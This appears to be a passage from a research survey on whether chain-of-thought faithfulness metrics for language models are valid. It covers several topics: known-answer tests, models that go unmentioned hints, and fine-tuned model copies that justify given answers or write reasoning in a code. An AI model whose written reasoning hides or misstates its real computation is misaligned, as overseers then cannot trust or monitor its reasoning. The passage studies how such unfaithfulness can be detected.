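| False positive | A partial patch opens a dormant route | Patch the whole state at the same place | Parts of the state whose real effects cancel out |
| False positive | The patch creates an unusual state | Measure its distance from normal states and vary the context | Hidden routes in contexts nobody tested |

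A check against false negatives can make false positives more likely. Forcing normal attention prevents the model from avoiding an edited number, but it also puts the model in an unusual state. In the addition problems, making the same edit to both copies of 511 provides independent evidence that the model normally uses the written number, because this test does not constrain attention. If only the forced-attention test had found an effect, the 73.3% result would be much weaker evidence.

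## Do the tests agree with one another and with known answers?

Checks for particular errors can't show how often a test reaches the right verdict. To measure that, researchers need chains of thought for which they already know the right verdict. Nobody can read a model's true reasoning off its internal states, so most papers compare a new score with older ones. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) state in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* that no gold-standard metric exists and that every current score is a proxy. Agreement between two scores therefore doesn't show that either is right, since they may share a flaw.

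*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two recent attempts to address this problem. In one, used in *FaithCoT-Bench*, experts label chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful, but they can judge only from the text. In the other, researchers build tasks in which the model's output reveals which intermediate computations must have taken place.

### Outputs that give a computation away

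Suppose the prompt for the triangle problem includes a note that wrongly gives the hypotenuse as 13.7 cm. If the model answers 30.7, it almost certainly used the note, because neither correct working nor an ordinary slip is likely to produce that number. The chain is faithful on this point if it cites the note as the source of 13.7, and unfaithful if it attributes the figure to the Pythagorean theorem. In the second case, the step containing that attribution is the unfaithful one. Researchers can therefore use the answer to label both the chain and the step, without guessing from the style of the reasoning.

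*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) builds on this principle. It tests metrics against labels that do not depend on anyone's reading of the text. Angdembay and colleagues report that, in this paper, metrics that perturb the reasoning chain had AUROCs below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

Labels of this kind are only available where a computation leaves a distinctive mark on the answer. An ordinary 30 can't serve as a label because it could come from the written 13, a memorised triangle or a lucky guess. The labels also cover only the computation that left the mark. In the example, 30.7 shows that the model used the note, but not whether it read the 13.7 from its own chain or straight from the prompt. The truth is unusually clear in such tasks, so failing on them is a bad sign for how a metric will do on harder cases. Even a metric that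 passes may fail on ordinary reasoning, where the things models leave out are less obvious.

### Should faithfulness labels judge a test of load-bearing steps?

Suppose the chain in the example falsely derives the 13.7 and then adds it to the legs. Changing 13.7 to 14.7 might well change the answer to 31.7. The step would then influence the answer despite being unfaithful, so a perfect test of influence would score badly against the faithfulness label.

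Angdembay and colleagues found this conflict in real chains. A step-removal score should rate chains for problems the model solved unaided as more faithful than chains in which a hint corrected the answer but is never mentioned. The score's AUROC on this comparison was 0.39 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.25 for Qwen2.5-7B, so it usually rated the hinted chains as more faithful.

An AUROC of 0.25 separates the two groups as well as 0.75 does, but in reverse, so the score clearly measures something, which Angdembay and colleagues call the coupling between answer and reasoning. They also concede that the experimental design partly produces this result, because the unaided chains come from problems the model can solve, so it can often recover when a step is deleted. They advise against treating deletion scores as the truth about faithfulness without checking them against human labels.

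Faithfulness labels are still a fair standard for scores presented by their developers as measures of faithfulness, as most are. A test of whether steps influence the answer needs a different benchmark, made of steps whose influence is known in advance. For example, a prompt could tell the model to pick a random number, write it down and use it later. The software makes the final choice of number when it samples the token, and the network does not contain that choice beforehand. A final answer that reliably fits the number must therefore depend on the written text. A second random number that the task never uses would serve as the matching negative case.

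### Giving two models different reasons for the same answer

Another way to obtain known answers is to change the facts a model has learned. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, make two versions of a model, one changed to treat Rihanna as a researcher and the other to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer no to "Is Rihanna a singer?", but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions research is then faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

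Their score, *diagnosticity*, is the share of such pairs in which a metric rates the faithful explanation higher:

> diagnosticity = (pairs where the faithful explanation scores higher) ÷ (all pairs)

Each metric has eight results, one for each of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on each of four kinds of task (fact checks, analogies, counting problems and questions that need several facts). The table covers the metrics meant for chains of thought. CC-SHAP uses Shapley values to compare which parts of the question influence the answer with which parts influence the chain of thought.

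| Metric | Lowest result | Highest result | Results above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering (truncation) | 0.29 | 0.75 | 2 of 8 |
| Filler text | 0.27 | 0.82 | 4 of 8 |
| Inserted mistakes | 0.41 | 0.60 | 4 of 8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.51 | 0.61 | 8 of 8 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.32 | 0.94 | 6 of 8 |

Zaman and Srivastava write that no metric beats the baseline of 0.5 across all models and tasks. Paraphrase does score above it in all eight results, but the margin is statistically significant in only five. The larger problem is that the other metrics are unstable. On the fact checks, the filler test rated the faithful explanation higher 82% of the time with Qwen and 28% with Gemma. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that cutting a short explanation leaves a fragment unlike normal text, and that the models react to this difference.

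Their baseline is also unfair to yes-or-no metrics. A pair counts as a success only if the faithful explanation scores strictly higher, so ties count as failures. Random yes-or-no verdicts would therefore succeed in 25% of pairs, not 50%. On the fact checks with Qwen, the yes-or-no version of the filler test scored 0.008, while the graded version scored 0.824. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that graded scores are more diagnostic. They may be right, but ties could explain much of the gap.

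### How known are these answers?

The main experiments state the false fact in the prompt instead of altering the model's weights. This assumes that the model reasons from the stated fact. The explanations are also synthetic, not written by the models.

To check whether the edits worked, Zaman and Srivastava measured which explanation in each pair the edited model assigned a higher probability. It was the explanation labelled faithful in nearly all the fact-checking pairs but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs. The analogy labels are therefore doubtful, which makes CC-SHAP's score of 0.94 on that task hard to interpret. The check is also indirect, since a model can assign a high probability to an explanation without having reasoned that way.

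They also repeated the experiment on Qwen with a method that does edit the weights. Across the eight scores on the fact checks, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.91, which they take as strong agreement. But two of the eight scores belong to yes-or-no metrics that scored almost zero both times. Without those two, the published figures give a correlation of −0.37. The filler test's score, for example, fell from 0.82 to 0.46 in the repeat. On the analogies, the two sets of results still agree, with a correlation of 0.89. For fact checks, the ranking of the useful metrics depends on how the researchers created the "known" answer.

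### Training a model to misuse its chain

In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) created known answers by fine-tuning copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open-weight reasoning model, on 5,000 examples for each of three puzzles. One copy learned to justify an answer given in the prompt, another to write its reasoning in a code, and a third to write reasoning about an unrelated puzzle before giving the right answer.

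They then removed, paraphrased or replaced each chain and compared the probability of the answer before (p) and after (p′). For removal, the score is

> necessity = (log p − log p′) / −(log p + log p′)

Each score singled out the fault it was meant to detect. Removing the reasoning identified the copy of the model that justified an answer it was given, paraphrasing the reasoning identified the copy that wrote it in code, and swapping in an irrelevant chain identified the copy that wrote about another puzzle. On one puzzle, however, the paraphrase signal faded later in training.

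But these are easy cases. When Liu and colleagues removed the reasoning chain of the copy that justified a given answer, the prompt still contained the correct answer, so any model that could repeat it would have kept its answer. The copy that wrote about another puzzle was given the same kind of irrelevant text it had learned to produce. These results show that the scores respond to extreme faults, but not that they would detect a model that works out an answer internally and then writes a plausible derivation.

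The formula also exaggerates small effects when the model is confident. If removing the chain lowers the answer's probability from 90% to 10%, necessity is 0.91. If it lowers the probability from 99% to 97%, necessity is still 0.50.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for healthy reasoning, so they use the original model as their healthy reference and assume that it has no serious faults. In this experiment, therefore, the only cases known for certain are the bad ones.

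### One contested measure as the standard for another

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* proposes measures that need no planted hint. In a faithful chain, it argues, information should pass from the prompt to the chain and from the chain to the answer. To measure *sufficiency*, a separate model reads only the chain, and the score is its remaining uncertainty about the answer. Two further measures use gradients. Let gₜ be the size of the gradient at token t, which reflects how strongly a small change there would affect the answer:

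> prompt share = Σ gₜ over the prompt ÷ Σ gₜ over all tokens
>
> chain share = Σ gₜ over the chain ÷ Σ gₜ over all tokens

A low prompt share and a high chain share should indicate that the answer relies on the chain.

The researchers tested the measures on exam questions where a hint had changed the answers of Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Four leading language models judged that 89.4% of Qwen's chains of thought and 54.3% of DeepSeek's acknowledged the hint's influence. Sufficiency and both gradient measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful. A measure of necessity, based on how much the answer's probabilities shift when the model can't attend to its chain, ranked DeepSeek higher. The researchers conclude that this measure is biased.

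With only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would give the correct ranking half the time. The differences are statistically significant, which shows that the two models differ on each measure but does not explain why they differ.

Length is one possible reason. The gradient measures are sums over tokens, so a longer chain tends to get a larger share, and a model could look more faithful just because it writes more. If every token mattered equally, then with a 200-token prompt and a 10-token answer, the prompt's share would be 0.33 for a 400-token chain and 0.11 for a 1,600-token chain.

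Researchers also dispute whether mentioning a hint is a good sign of faithfulness, and judges disagree about what counts as a mention. When Young compared two ways of classifying the same chains, their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.28 out of 1, and as low as 0.06 for hints that gave someone's opinion. Sun and colleagues left hint tests out of their own comparison for this reason. The validation therefore can't show whether the necessity measure that pointed the "wrong" way is biased or detected that DeepSeek relied more on its chains while saying less about the hint.

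*CASE* (2026), which trains models to be more faithful, evaluates them mainly with filler text and early answering. It chose these because it interprets *A Causal Lens* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) as ranking them among the most reliable metrics. But in the February 2025 version of that study, paraphrase was the most reliable, and early answering scored above 0.5 in only two of eight results. *CASE* also measures direct and indirect effects, which separate the prompt's influence on the answer from the chain's.

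### Does raising one score raise the others?

Sun and colleagues test whether metrics agree by training a model to do better on one and measuring how its scores on the others change. If two metrics measure the same property, a model that improves on one should also improve on the other. In their framework, FaithMATE, a model writes several reasoning chains per question. They score each chain with one metric, then train the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chains or to prefer them to the lowest-scoring ones.

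The experiments used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The scores came from the four text edits that Lanham and colleagues introduced, the unlearning test of Tutek and colleagues, and CC-SHAP, which was used only for evaluation.

| Trained on | Evaluated on | Cases in which the other score rose |
|---|---|---|
| A text edit | Another text edit | 96 of 144 (67%) |
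| A text edit | Unlearning | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| Unlearning | A text edit or CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 (85%) |

Sun and colleagues describe the link between text edits and unlearning as asymmetric, with unlearning the more reliable target. The counts, 83% and 85%, are too close to support this much, but the sizes of the gains support it more. Training on filler text raised the unlearning score about 80% as much as training on unlearning itself did, but on the logic questions, training on early answering raised it only 23% as much.

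The clearest conflict was between the inserted-mistake and paraphrase tests. Training a model to react to mistakes made its paraphrase score worse in 8 of 12 cases. To score well, the model's answer must change when a mistake is inserted but stay the same when the text is paraphrased, so a model that becomes more sensitive to any change in its text will improve on the first test and get worse on the second.

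Sun and colleagues combined the weights of Llama models trained on different text edits. Merging the models trained on early answering and filler raised the early-answering score from 0.12 in the original model to 0.38, and the mistake score from 0.10 to 0.23. But all six merged models did worse than the original on paraphrase. If merging made the models more sensitive to changes in the text generally, that would explain both results, even if the chains described the models' reasoning no better than before.

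Greater confidence may also raise several scores at once. All the text-edit scores except paraphrase measure how far the probability of the model's answer falls after the edit. If an edit leaves the model guessing among four options, that probability falls 35 points from a starting value of 60%, but 70 points from 95%. Training raised accuracy on the science questions by about 6 to 8 points on average, so the models may well have become more confident. Training on randomly chosen chains would show how much the scores rise for this reason alone.

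FaithMATE shows which scores change together, but Sun and colleagues do not claim that it shows which scores are valid. The average gain was small, at 0.013 when models imitated good chains and 0.020 when they learned to prefer them.

### Which disagreements are real?

Many conflicting results come from tests that measure different things, so both results can be correct. If two sentences both supply the 13, deleting either one may not change the answer, while replacing the whole chain with dots changes it.

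| Results that seem to conflict | What differs | Real disagreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one step has no effect, but removing the whole chain does | Single step or whole chain | No |
| An edit changes the answer only if the model rewrites the later steps | Direct or total effect | No |
| The steps affect the answer, but the chain omits a hint that did too | Used or fully described | No |
| A text edit produces the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases and a patch on the same steps in 76.9% | How the tester changes the step | Yes, about the size of the effect |
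| The filler test prefers faithful explanations with Qwen and unfaithful ones with Gemma | The model | Yes, if the labels are right |

A low correlation between two scores is therefore not always a problem. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares two measures across 56 combinations of model and benchmark and finds a correlation of 0.05. The first is how often the model is confident of its answer by the middle of the chain. The second is whether that confidence arrives at the same time as the answer in the text. A model that settles on an answer early can state it then or keep writing as if undecided, so there is little reason to expect the two measures to correlate.

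A finding can also change depending on whether the test measures the whole chain or only its last step. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports no clear link between a chain's overall unfaithfulness and the model's uncertainty about its answer. Unfaithfulness at the answer step alone did correlate with uncertainty, at between 0.33 and 0.80 depending on the model and dataset. The correlation weakened for steps further from the answer and sometimes reversed.

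Random variation can also make two tests appear to disagree, so researchers can first check how well one test agrees with itself. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* does this by estimating each step's importance through resampling, splitting the rollouts into two halves and using one half to predict which steps are important according to the other. The predictions reached only about 0.5 to 0.6 in area under the precision–recall curve. Perfect predictions would score 1, and guessing would score about 0.02 because so few steps are important.

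Language models that read only the text did far worse. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of that ceiling. Models trained for the task reached 0.28 to 0.30 on chains with wrong answers, but only 0.07 to 0.10 on chains with right answers. The gap is too large to be noise, and a difference in definitions can't explain it, because the trained models learned to predict the same quantity that the labels record. In correct chains, the text gave them little information about which steps had raised the chance of reaching the answer.
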